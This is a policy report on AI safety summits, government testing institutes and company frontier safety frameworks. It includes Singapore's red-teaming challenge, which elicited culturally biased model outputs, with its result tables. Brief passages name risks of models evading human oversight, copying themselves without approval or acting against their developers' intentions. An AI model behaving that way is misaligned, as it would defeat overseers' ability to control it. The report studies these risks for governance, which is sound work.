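To test whether a model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, testers can write questions that normally require a specialist, push the model as hard as they can to answer, and compare its answers with those of human experts. The correct answers don't vary by country. If the model fails even then, a less skilled user will probably get little out of it, but if it succeeds, the testers have learned something about a dangerous ability that other users might exploit.

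A recruitment tool is harder to test. Testers can send it pairs of CVs that are identical except for the applicant's name, and compare the scores. This is useful, but the result may be different for another kind of job, another set of names, or an employer who changes the model's instructions. The harm also depends on what the employer does with the scores. A recruiter who reads every application may notice that the ranking is wrong, but one who reads only the top ten won't see the applicants it wrongly left out.

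The harm a biased hiring tool does also depends on how many employers use it. People rejected by one company's tool can apply elsewhere, but if most employers in an industry buy the same tool, the same applicants may lose their chance at nearly all of them, even though the model behaves identically in both cases. A laboratory test cannot measure this, because the testers would need to know how many employers use the tool and for which decisions.

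Testing a model is the wrong way to assess some societal risks. Whether call-centre workers lose their jobs to AI depends on prices, wages and managers' decisions, and the market determines whether a few companies gain too much power. To assess these risks, governments need employment statistics and competition inquiries more than better benchmarks.

The institutes understand part of this problem. At the network's 2026 meeting, Singapore's AI Safety Institute published an essay on how to test whole AI systems, not just the models inside them. According to the AI Security Institute's summary, evaluators should identify the risks relevant to a particular use, build realistic test environments and representative datasets, and judge both the outcome and how the system reached it. Marietje Schaake's roundtable at Bletchley had asked for much the same thing almost three years earlier.

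The UK stopped focusing on bias partly because the government chose to treat crime, but not bias, as part of security. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the change, because fraud also depends on who uses a model, on whom and how often, and the institute kept fraud in its remit. A different government could put bias back, although the institute's testers would need methods suited to it.

### How Singapore tested models for cultural bias

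In late 2024 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes the digital economy, ran an example of such a test. It was a "red teaming" exercise, in which people try to provoke failures in a system so that its developers can fix them. IMDA worked with Humane Intelligence, an American non-profit, and with partner institutes in nine countries: China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam. Only Japan, Singapore and South Korea belong to the network of institutes. China, which had been left out of the Bletchley testing session, took part through the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

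IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes the design in detail. The organisers first had to decide what counted as bias. The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, a commonly used set of test questions, covers prejudices relevant to English speakers in the United States. So in October, experts in language, sociology and culture from the nine countries met online, collected examples of local stereotypes, and voted on which kinds worried them most. The Indian experts' top concern was caste, which is not one of the American benchmark's nine categories. The South Koreans added physical appearance. The Vietnamese wanted to include prejudice against young people, because their society tends to favour the old.

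In November, 54 of these experts came to Singapore to question four models: Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Meta's Llama 3.1, Cohere's Aya and Singapore's own SEA-LION. The organisers gave each country three of the models without naming them. They asked participants to write as ordinary users would, without tricks or hacking. In tests for dangerous abilities, by contrast, evaluators push models as hard as they can. Participants flagged responses they thought were biased and explained why. They could use up to three prompts in each attempt and earned more points for using fewer. Trained annotators then decided whether each flagged response was biased.

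One participant asked the model for a short conversation between three Singaporean prisoners, one convicted of gambling, one of drunkenness and one of drug use. The model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drinker an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name, which matched local stereotypes about these groups. No sentence in the conversation is offensive by itself, and a tester who did not know Singapore would probably have seen nothing wrong.

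Participants flagged 2,209 responses in English and the regional languages, and annotators accepted 1,335 of them. In 86.1% of the accepted cases, a single prompt was enough to elicit the response.

| Type of bias | English: accepted / flagged | Regional languages: accepted / flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 103 / 218 (47.2%) | 245 / 352 (69.6%) |
| Geography or national identity | 88 / 180 (48.9%) | 214 / 330 (64.8%) |
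| Race, religion or ethnicity | 115 / 207 (55.6%) | 190 / 298 (63.8%) |
| Social and economic status | 67 / 145 (46.2%) | 186 / 281 (66.2%) |
| Concerns particular to one country | 35 / 79 (44.3%) | 92 / 119 (77.3%) |
| All | 408 / 829 (49.2%) | 927 / 1,380 (67.2%) |

In December, another 308 people from seven countries took part online. They flagged 3,104 responses, of which annotators accepted 1,887, or about 61%.

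Participants were looking for bias and submitted only the responses they thought were biased. The percentages measure how often annotators agreed with them. The figures do not mean that models gave biased answers half or two-thirds of the time, and they cannot be used to estimate how often an ordinary user in Jakarta or Seoul would get one.

IMDA took the higher regional figure as a sign that the models' safeguards work less well outside English, but warned that participants' language skills and other factors may have affected it. Grading may also have contributed, because staff connected with IMDA judged the English responses while each country had its own annotator for the regional ones, and some annotators may have been stricter than others. The results cannot be used to rank the four models, because participants asked them different questions.

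Even the experts disagreed about which responses were harmful. In one case, a man from the Indian state of Bihar asked for help finding a partner, and the model suggested cities in Bihar. A participant flagged this as lacking regional inclusivity, but IMDA pointed out that many Indians look for a partner from their own region. Some prompts forced the model to choose between two groups, and a model that always picks the first option might look prejudiced when it is not. Annotators disliked having to label every response either "harmful" or "not harmful". IMDA found annotation the hardest part of the project because it required people who knew each language and culture well, and those people needed training and time.

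Despite these limits, the exercise showed that ordinary requests can easily produce biased answers, and it gave IMDA material to build automated tests. It also brought outsiders with local knowledge into safety testing. The 54 experts did not represent the public as a whole, but they helped decide what to test for, a larger role than the Bletchley participants had offered anyone outside government and industry. Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) presents such work as support for the network's testing.

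The next round covered data leaks rather than bias. Over 80 participants from 14 Asian countries looked for ways in which AI applications leak data, and observers from the network attended, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026). Privacy is also a societal concern, and testing applications is closer to real use than testing models. But a second round on bias, with the same questions for every model and several annotators for each language, would have made the first round's findings much more reliable.

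### Societal harms in the science report

The science report that governments backed at Bletchley reviews existing evidence, so it can cover harms that no institute knows how to test for. In the Seoul Statement of Intent, governments said they meant to use such assessments to "guide and align" their policies "where appropriate".

The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, as quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), sorts risks into three classes: misuse, such as help with cyber or biological attacks; malfunction, including loss of control; and "systemic risks", which come from the use of AI on a large scale throughout the economy and society and include heavy job losses. The report therefore still covers some of the societal harms that the British and American institutes no longer emphasise.

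"Systemic" is narrower than "societal", however. The report deals with risks that arise "at the frontier" of what general-purpose systems can do. Old, simple software that wrongly cuts off thousands of people's benefits causes serious societal harm, but it is far from the frontier. A single landlord who uses a new model to turn away tenants of one ethnic group is also hard to call a systemic risk, unless many landlords do the same.

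Governments can also use the report selectively. In the letter about renaming the UK institute, Kyle cited the 2025 edition for its warning that danger may come from AI models themselves as well as from malicious users. That warning supports the institute's work on loss of control, but it does not address whether bias should be left to others.

### Pre-release testing in late 2026

The biggest recent change in government testing has come from the US and is almost entirely about hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with advanced cybersecurity abilities. On 2 June President Donald Trump signed an order on AI and security, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack.

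Trump told agencies to develop a classified benchmark for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence service, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other "trusted partners". The government helps choose these partners, and a public release may come later still.

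CAISI has no named role in the order. The Treasury and the security agencies lead the work, and the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, is only one of those they consult. Although the US had joined the 2023 statement, which referred to "societal risks", the order has no tests for bias, disinformation or effects on work.

Whether the framework is really voluntary is disputed. In the order, Trump ruled out using it to create a mandatory licence or require approval before release. A legal analysis in Just Security argues that he could not have imposed either anyway without authority from an existing or new act of Congress.

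Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank strongly critical of the administration, argues that the government has built a licensing system in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, Mythos and Fable, from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. Conner infers that OpenAI had taken note of what happened to Anthropic. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

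That inference is plausible but hard to prove, since OpenAI may have had its own reasons to cooperate. The case of Anthropic is clearer because the government used legal force. Conner concedes that this action may have been legitimate, and objects mainly to the secrecy and the lack of any check by Congress or the courts. At Bletchley, governments and companies did not agree on any consequence for a model that looked dangerous. The US government has now shown that it can stop a release, but it used export controls, which are outside the testing framework.

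The administration finished the framework on 3 August without publishing the document, the measures it uses or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework concerns models' hacking abilities, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The text was still secret in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). That month the administration reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued under the Freedom of Information Act. It then declined to produce key documents anyway, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

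Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published list of hacking tests could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. At the network's 2026 meeting, the Canadian institute similarly argued for as much openness as possible while withholding sensitive test material. But the American government has also withheld the scheme's rules, including which models it covers. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI...* (Conner, 2026) adds that it is unclear whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the UK's institute and others in the network could lose early access to the American models they most need to test.

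## The Seoul texts, 2024: risk thresholds, inclusivity and company promises

Six months after Bletchley, governments and companies agreed on three main texts at the AI Seoul Summit. On 21 May 2024, leaders of ten countries and the EU endorsed a short declaration, and 16 companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a longer statement the next day. The governments covered more subjects than they had at Bletchley, including skills, languages and energy use. But their most specific plan addressed only the most severe risks from frontier AI, and the companies made the firmest promise at the summit.

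### From one goal to three

The agenda that governments signed at Bletchley covered only frontier risks. In the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), leaders recognised safety, innovation and inclusivity as "inter-related goals". They did not rank the three or say what should happen when two of them conflict, for example when a safety test would delay a useful product.

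The declaration uses mild verbs. Leaders called for cooperation to protect human rights, democratic values and privacy, and advocated policies that promote cultural, linguistic and gender diversity. They used the mildest verb, "note", for the companies' commitments, and gave nobody the job of checking whether the companies kept them.

The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) uses the three goals as headings, with six articles on safety, four on innovation and three on inclusivity. Effects on workers and the environment come under innovation, so ministers treated them less as risks than as conditions for a healthy AI industry. They encouraged developers to consider their energy use and adopt low-power chips. They also welcomed efforts to explore how people could be "upskilled and reskilled" to raise innovation and productivity,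 but did not mention people who lose their jobs.

Ministers also praised the "transformative benefits" of AI in welfare, education and healthcare, including "automated procedures", but the article contains nothing about errors or appeals.

Some of the harms that governments had named at Bletchley are missing from both of these government texts. Neither contains the words "bias", "disinformation" or "discrimination".

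### What inclusivity meant

In the ministerial statement, inclusivity mostly means access to AI and its benefits. Ministers said the benefits should be "shared equitably" and reach vulnerable groups. They committed to promoting AI education and digital literacy, and recognised a need for more joint research with developing countries. They also wanted developers to reflect different cultures and languages in the design and use of AI.

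For many signatories, these aims may well matter more than frontier testing. But people can take an AI course and use a model in their own language without having any say in how governments or companies control the technology.

Only one passage in the inclusivity articles deals with taking part in decisions, and the participants it describes are countries. Ministers wanted governance to be more inclusive and said they would encourage developing countries to join shared projects and talks. Leaders similarly promised in their declaration to include "a wide range of international stakeholders" in conversations about governance, reasoning that AI will affect all states.

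The ministerial statement mentions citizens once, as users of digital public services, and civil society twice, both times as a partner in identifying risk thresholds. The clearest chance for people outside government and industry to take part was therefore in the safety work.

### The safety articles

The first safety article is the broadest. Ministers called it "imperative to guard against the full spectrum of AI risks", including risks from systems already in use. They encouraged everyone who develops or deploys AI to "assess, prevent, mitigate and remedy adverse impacts". "Remedy" implies redress for people harmed by AI, but ministers did not promise to provide any themselves.

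The next three articles narrow the subject to frontier models and severe risks. Ministers recognised that governments have a role in setting up frameworks to manage these risks and in promoting "credible external evaluations" of models that could pose them. Their two examples of severe risk were models helping with chemical or biological weapons and models evading human oversight.

The criteria for assessing a model's risks are wider than those examples. They cover its abilities, its safeguards, the settings in which people use it and its "reach". The last two could have brought in societal harms such as biased hiring, which grow as more employers use a tool. However, ministers wrote only that the criteria "may include" such factors, and did not apply them to any societal harm of this kind.

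The last two safety articles cover developers' responsibility and cooperation between AI safety institutes. In them, ministers recognised a need for testing methods that consider "cultural and linguistic diversity". Singapore's exercise on cultural bias put this into practice later that year.

### How firm the governments' promises were

| Who | Subject | Wording | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | The company commitments | "note" | 1, recognises |
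| Leaders | Involving others | "will actively include" them in conversations | 2, intends |
| Ministers | Managing frontier risks | "recognize our role to establish frameworks" | 1, recognises |
| Ministers | Reskilling workers | "welcome collaborative efforts to explore measures" | 1, recognises |
| Ministers | Remedying harm | "encourage all relevant actors" | 2, encourages |
| Ministers | Energy and resource use | "encourage AI developers and deployers" to consider it | 2, encourages |
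| Ministers | Safety testing | "plan to share best practices and evaluation datasets, as appropriate" | 2, intends |
| Ministers | Risk thresholds | "plan to collaborate", with "the ambition" of proposals before Paris | 2, intends |
| Ministers | Science reports | "resolve to work together to advance" them | 3, named action |
| Ministers | AI education | "are committed to promoting" it | 3, named action |
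| Ministers | Access to AI resources for researchers | "are committed to enhancing" it | 3, named action |

The step 3 grades are generous because ministers named no programme or budget, and the grade for Bletchley's research network was generous too. Ministers were readier to commit to spreading AI than to limiting its harms. They wrote that they "are committed" to something four times, always under innovation or inclusivity and never under safety.

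### What became of the thresholds plan

A threshold is a point, fixed in advance, at which a developer must take extra precautions or stop. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, distinguish four main kinds:

- **A training compute threshold** depends on how much computation a developer used to train the model. The EU's AI Act, for example, uses 10^25 operations to identify general-purpose models with systemic risks.
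- **A capability threshold** depends on what the model can do and on which safeguards would be adequate.
- **A red line** is an ability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards, such as copying itself without human approval.
- **A risk threshold**, in the strict sense, combines the probability of harm with its severity. Aviation and nuclear power use thresholds of this kind.

The Seoul ministers planned to work with companies, civil society and academia to identify the point at which frontier AI would pose severe risks without proper safeguards, and to define which capabilities are dangerous. They hoped to have proposals for consideration before the Paris summit in February 2025.

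Ministers had planned to work on proposals for risk thresholds and had not promised to adopt any, but officials soon described this in stronger terms. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, countries were "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". The OECD, an economic organisation of mostly rich democracies, wrote that they had "committed to setting risk thresholds".

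The OECD's *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems* cited the Seoul commitments among the reasons for asking six open questions. The consultation opened on 26 July 2024 and closed on 1 October, after the OECD extended the original deadline of 10 September. Anyone could post an answer on the OECD's website after logging in with a Google, Microsoft or Apple account or through a commenting service.

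Forty-five people took part in the OECD's public consultation. The questions were hard for anyone new to the subject. One was how far "AI risk thresholds based on compute power are appropriate to mitigate risks". Participants recommended 79 publications and other resources, which suggests that many of them already followed the field closely. The consultation was open to anyone, but 45 volunteers cannot represent public opinion.

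Schuett and colleagues analysed the answers and found that participants disagreed about thresholds based on computing power. Twenty-five called computing power an imperfect proxy for risk. The most common view, held by 26 participants, was that compute thresholds should only complement other kinds. Fourteen suggested thresholds that reflect a system's setting and number of users, similar to the criteria ministers had listed in Seoul. On how to set thresholds, twelve stressed expert assessment and eight stressed public consultation.

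Alongside the consultation, the same team surveyed 166 experts, out of 379 invited. The experts rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). These are the average scores for some statements on who should take part:

| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| Panels of stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
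| Research institutions should provide input | 1.43 |
| Civil society should provide input | 1.28 |
| AI companies should provide input | 1.12 |
| The people most affected should provide input | 1.04 |
| The public should provide input | 0.66 |

The experts supported public input, but less than input from any other group they rated. Some participants doubted that the public, or even the people most at risk, had enough technical knowledge to contribute much.

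That objection is strong when applied to estimating a risk, but weak when applied to deciding how much risk to tolerate. At a meeting on 14 November 2024, summarised by the OECD (2025), some experts separated the size of a risk, which evidence can help to establish, from the amount of risk to tolerate, which is a question of values. Specialists are better placed to estimate how much a model would help someone build a weapon, but their training gives them no special authority to decide how high a chance of mass death everyone else should accept.

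Participants at that meeting saw preliminary results from the survey and the consultation, and questioned whether thresholds were always appropriate. A threshold makes sense where danger rises sharply above a certain value, as with speed limits, but it may not suit other settings.

Thresholds were still under discussion when the Paris summit took place. The OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* describes a session that the OECD and the UK's institute organised at a conference linked to the summit, on whether thresholds "could be a useful way" to put a shared understanding of frontier risk into practice. People from the nuclear and aviation industries attended, along with Google DeepMind, Meta, the EU's AI Office and the outside groups Humane Intelligence and SaferAI, according to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. Governments left thresholds out of the Paris statement. The full survey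 and consultation results came out in August 2025, six months after ministers' target date.

### What the companies promised

The companies also agreed to set thresholds, in firmer language. In the commitments, which AGORA reproduces, each company promises to define the point at which a severe risk would be "intolerable", explain how it chose that point, and set out what it will do if a model reaches it. In the extreme, companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot bring the risk below the threshold. They also agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold.

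The companies have wide discretion over whom they consult. They agreed to define thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". The ministers' plan names civil society as a partner, but a company could reasonably claim to have met its promise after consulting only government officials.

Only one of the companies' promises deals directly with societal risks. As one of eight "best practices", they promised to "prioritize research on societal risks posed by frontier AI models and systems". This reaches step 3 at most. The companies did not say which societal risks they meant, how much research they would do, or what it would take priority over, so an outsider would find it very hard to show that a company had broken the promise. Their published safety frameworks need only cover severe risks, so a company can write a complete one without mentioning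 discrimination or jobs.

Companies also promised to explain "how, if at all, external actors" take part in assessing a model's risks, judging whether the safety framework is adequate, and checking that the company follows it. Their examples of external actors were governments, civil society, academics and the public. By naming the public, they went further than the leaders or ministers did. The promise is only to disclose, so its usefulness depends on companies writing the explanations and people reading them.

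Finally, the companies expected their approaches to change as the science developed, and said they would explain any changes in public updates.

### Who published a framework

The companies' deadline was the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. MLex (2025) reported that on 7 February the UK government added Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai to the list. That made 20 signatories, three of them Chinese.

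The Midas Project (2025), a non-profit that monitors technology companies, graded the original 16 just after the deadline and found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge. Six companies received an F, and the highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies, summarised the same assessment as showing that six companies had "fully met" the commitments, four had partly complied and six had fallen short. "Fully met" is a generous description, since no company was graded above a B-. The Midas Project also found vague thresholds at every company, including those that had published on time.

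By late 2025, twelve of the 20 signatories had published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six with none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) likewise counts eight signatories that had failed to honour the commitment, including all three Chinese companies.

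The total was still twelve in September 2026, when *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared the published frameworks. Most of the twelve companies had no framework when they signed the Seoul commitments, and the public deadline probably helped prompt them to publish one. The summit did not prompt all of the frameworks, since companies began publishing such policies in September 2023, according to METR.

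### What the frameworks contain

Published frameworks can still be weak. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers acknowledge that this standard is severe for a young field, and they scored written commitments, which may differ from what a company does. But higher scores were within reach, since a company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%.

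Almost every company scored 0% on seeking outside guidance or public input about how much risk to accept. Yet in the versions that Stelling and colleagues assessed, xAI set its limit for misuse at more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, and left it unclear what probability of such harm it would accept. The two definitions serve slightly different purposes, but technical knowledge cannot explain a gap that wide. The companies judged how much loss was acceptable on behalf of everyone their models might affect.

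All the companies had agreed in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards proved insufficient, but they scored little better on this promise. Most lacked a clear, binding commitment to halt development in that situation. The highest score was half marks, which four companies received. One of them, xAI, had written only that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system.

It is harder to tell whether companies follow their frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes outside assessments of compliance as limited so far, partly because most frameworks are recent, little information is public and no standard external audit exists.

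### How the frameworks have changed

Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions at seven companies to test how well companies explain their revisions. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially, 230 (75%) became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document.

Companies gave some explanation for eight of the revisions. For 64% of the material changes, a reader relying on these explanations could not have told what had changed and in which direction. The companies mentioned the general subject of about half of those changes and did not mention the rest, which made up 30% of the total. They were also less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. Readers could not have identified 70% of the weakenings as such from the explanations, compared with 52% of the strengthenings.

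Two of the changes directly concern the Seoul promises. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research originally referred to a substantial acceleration, "e.g. 2x", over the rates of 2020 to 2024. The company later removed the number and replaced the dates with "historical rates", which makes it harder to tell whether a model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". The next version kept only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and the company's twelve-item list of changes did not mention this.

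xAI published no explanation for any of its four revisions, which is hard to reconcile with its pledge to give reasons. The other companies have a stronger case that they kept the pledge, because a general account can give reasons without listing every change. Zhu does not accuse anyone of deliberate concealment. The exact percentages also warrant some caution, since AI models did much of the coding and no second person checked it independently.

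Lawmakers have since turned parts of the pledge into legal duties. California's law on frontier AI, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and to justify any material change within thirty days. A company that violates its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million, though Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. Zhu found no drop in unexplained changes after the law took effect, but eight revisions are too few to judge the law by. In the EU, companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI must send their frameworks, and each update, to the AI Office.

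### Two companies on outside involvement

In the 2025 framework that Stelling and colleagues examined, Google DeepMind wrote that "relevant high-quality research" and "information shared through industry forums" informed its thresholds. This earned the company 10% for seeking external guidance, a criterion on which nearly every other company scored zero. These are outside sources, but an industry forum is a meeting of companies, and reading published research does not involve the public. For the risk of models acting against their developers' intentions, Google DeepMind described its thresholds as "exploratory" and set no criteria for acceptable risk.

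Anthropic has developed outside scrutiny further. In the version of its policy that the same study assessed, the company said it would seek external input while assessing a model's capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in effect from 8 July, has a section on external review of its risk reports, which covers the selection of reviewers, the timing of their work and their access, and the contents of the review. This is closer to an inspection than anything in Google DeepMind's wording. But selecting reviewers is different from asking the public a question, and under the Seoul wording a company can do either or neither.

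Outside access has since received more attention. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving third-party evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same step, according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026). That month, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models and invited public comments for six weeks. The code is separate from Microsoft's safety framework, but a company could consult the public on a framework in the same way.

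### Criticism of the pledge, and its defenders

The Midas Project, the main civil society group to check whether companies kept the Seoul pledge, objected to how they had carried it out. Jimmy Pham, its programme manager, said governments and campaigners must stop companies from "profiting from the reputational benefits of safety promises" that they do not keep. But the group's director, Tyler Johnston, called the commitments themselves "an extraordinary step forward for responsible AI development".

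*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), an academic study of AI governance, is harsher about the design, describing the Seoul commitments as "voluntary pledges by self-selected participants" that companies can revise on their own. A company that lowers its safety standards saves money, which gives its rivals a commercial reason to follow. The companies' frameworks offer some support for this worry. Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic both had clauses allowing them to consider competitors' practices, and Anthropic wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer of dangerous models lacked equivalent ones.

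*New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, praised the companies' pledge as perhaps the best possible short of a specific policy for all. But it added that people paid almost no attention to what such documents said or whether companies followed them. The later studies have answered part of that complaint, though private researchers did them and the governments that announced the pledge had appointed nobody to do that work.

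The UK's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, presented Seoul as the start of a second phase in which the world "takes concrete steps". Companies would set thresholds "beyond which they won't release their models", and countries would work together to define where risks become severe. The best argument for the loose wording is that nobody had reliable methods for estimating these risks, so a precise threshold set in 2024 might have been wrong. That is a fair defence of vague thresholds, but it barely excuses saying little about public involvement, because a company can say whom it consulted without any new science.

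## The Paris statement, 2025: work, energy and market power come in, testing drops out

France hosted the third summit, the AI Action Summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. It had five topics: AI for the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that this scope was broader than that of the first two summits. The Paris statement covers access, jobs, competition and the environment, and backs three new projects. It mentions neither risk thresholds nor safety testing, although the Seoul ministers had hoped to have proposals on thresholds ready for Paris.

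### Six priorities and three projects

The final text, which the Prime Minister of Canada published, has six numbered parts. In one of them the signatories affirm six priorities:

- wider access to AI, to reduce digital divides
- AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy
- innovation without market concentration
- uses of AI that have a good effect on work and labour markets
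- AI that is sustainable "for people and the planet"
- better coordinated international governance

The most striking addition is market power, which the Bletchley Declaration did not mention. The Paris signatories wanted innovation to thrive by "avoiding market concentration driving industrial recovery and development". The phrase seems to lack a comma after "concentration" and presumably means that a less concentrated market would help industry. The signatories treated concentration as an obstacle to innovation. They did not discuss what a few dominant companies might do to workers, customers or elections, and they did not ask competition authorities to do anything.

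On work, the Paris statement goes further than the Seoul ministers, who had written mainly about reskilling people to raise productivity. It keeps skills and productivity and adds working conditions and "social dialogue", the usual term for talks between employers, unions and governments. It does not mention job losses. The statement says that energy was discussed "at a Summit for the first time". Ministers had already touched on energy at Seoul, under innovation, but the Paris statement makes sustainability a separate priority.

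The statement describes the three projects after its list of priorities. A "Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator" would support public and private projects with data, computing power, money, audits and training. An observatory would study the energy impact of AI with the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that publishes energy statistics and forecasts. A network of observatories on work would pool knowledge about how AI affects jobs, workplaces and training.

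### Grading the text

| Subject | Wording | Step |
|---|---|---|
| The six priorities | "affirmed the following main priorities" | 2, intends |
| Public-interest AI platform | "Founding members have launched" it | 4, named action with responsible bodies |
| Energy observatory | discussion has led to "welcoming an observatory" | 1, recognises |
| Network of observatories on work | "recognize the need to enhance our shared knowledge" through it | 1, recognises |
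| Rights, equality, consumers and safety | "underline the need for a global reflection" | 1, recognises |
| Earlier voluntary commitments | "note" them | 1, recognises |
| Information integrity | "will keep addressing the risks" | 2, intends |
| UN dialogue and scientific panel on AI | "reaffirmed their commitment to initiate" them | 3, named action |

The platform is the first item in any of the summit declarations to reach step 4, but it commits only its founding members, not the other signatories. A footnote in the French presidency's release of the statement names nine of the founders: Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia. The Canadian version has no footnotes, so its readers cannot tell which governments are responsible.

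The two observatories get low grades because governments only "welcomed" one and recognised a need that the other would meet. They gave no date or budget for either, and did not say who would run the network on work.

### What the signatories left out

The statement covers safety in one paragraph of three sentences. The signatories say that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety", praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits, note the resulting voluntary commitments, and promise to continue work on information integrity and transparency. They do not mention frontier models or severe risks. Their closest reference to testing is the word "audit" in the list of things the platform may support.

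The word "risks" occurs only once in the Paris statement, in the sentence on information integrity, and the statement does not mention bias, discrimination or surveillance. It covers more societal subjects than the Bletchley Declaration but is less specific about societal harm, because it presents most of those subjects as aims. For example, it says that AI should be good for labour markets but not how AI might damage them.

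The Paris statement mentions citizens once, as people affected by rapid change, and civil society once, among the participants who "gathered in Paris". The signatories recognise a need for "inclusive multistakeholder dialogues" on governance, but set up none and give civil society no continuing role. They do not mention the citizen consultation France arranged before the summit.

The French organisers gave outside groups a larger role than the text suggests. Singh and Verdier, who co-chaired a working group on AI governance, write in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that the group met for seven months before the summit and included 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations. Some outside groups also signed the Paris statement. The list of signatories in the French release has 73 entries, including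 the Center for Democracy and Technology, the European consumer organisation BEUC, Partnership on AI and the AI company Hugging Face. The Bletchley and Seoul lists contain only governments and the EU. But the French list includes no trade union, and the list that Canada published omits all the outside groups.

### The leaked draft

Critics had most of the text before the summit began. In *Leaked*, the AI policy publication Transformer reproduced a draft dated 30 January that is almost identical to the statement governments signed twelve days later. The French release has footnotes that Transformer's copy lacks, including one that limits the statement to civil uses of AI.

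In the January draft, the signatories "take notes of efforts and discussions" in international forums on AI governance. The version that the Council of the European Union circulated on 7 February replaced this sentence with one saying that they had "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance", probably a reference to the working group, whose job was to map the field. The final text restored the January wording.

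According to the Council of the European Union, the European Commission showed drafts to EU governments' officials on 14, 21 and 31 January, invited written comments, and reflected their feedback in the version it submitted on 4 February. Any requests they made after 30 January did not add testing, thresholds or a new commitment on societal harms, so the experts' criticism of the leaked draft in effect applied to the final text too.

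### Two complaints about Paris

Most of the experts Transformer quoted complained that governments had neglected severe risks. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, which campaigns against the dangers of very advanced AI, called the draft "a wasted opportunity" and said it was "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". Herbie Bradley, who used to work at the UK's AI Safety Institute, said it contained nothing concrete on technical research or government testing. An anonymous expert wanted governments to say they would prepare for companies becoming able to build human-level AI within a few years.

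The missing thresholds are the best evidence for this complaint. The Seoul plan was only an intention, so no government broke a promise by dropping it. But governments could have told the public in one sentence that the work was late or that they had changed their minds. According to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, people who work on AI safety had expected governments to respect the process begun at Bletchley even if priorities shifted.

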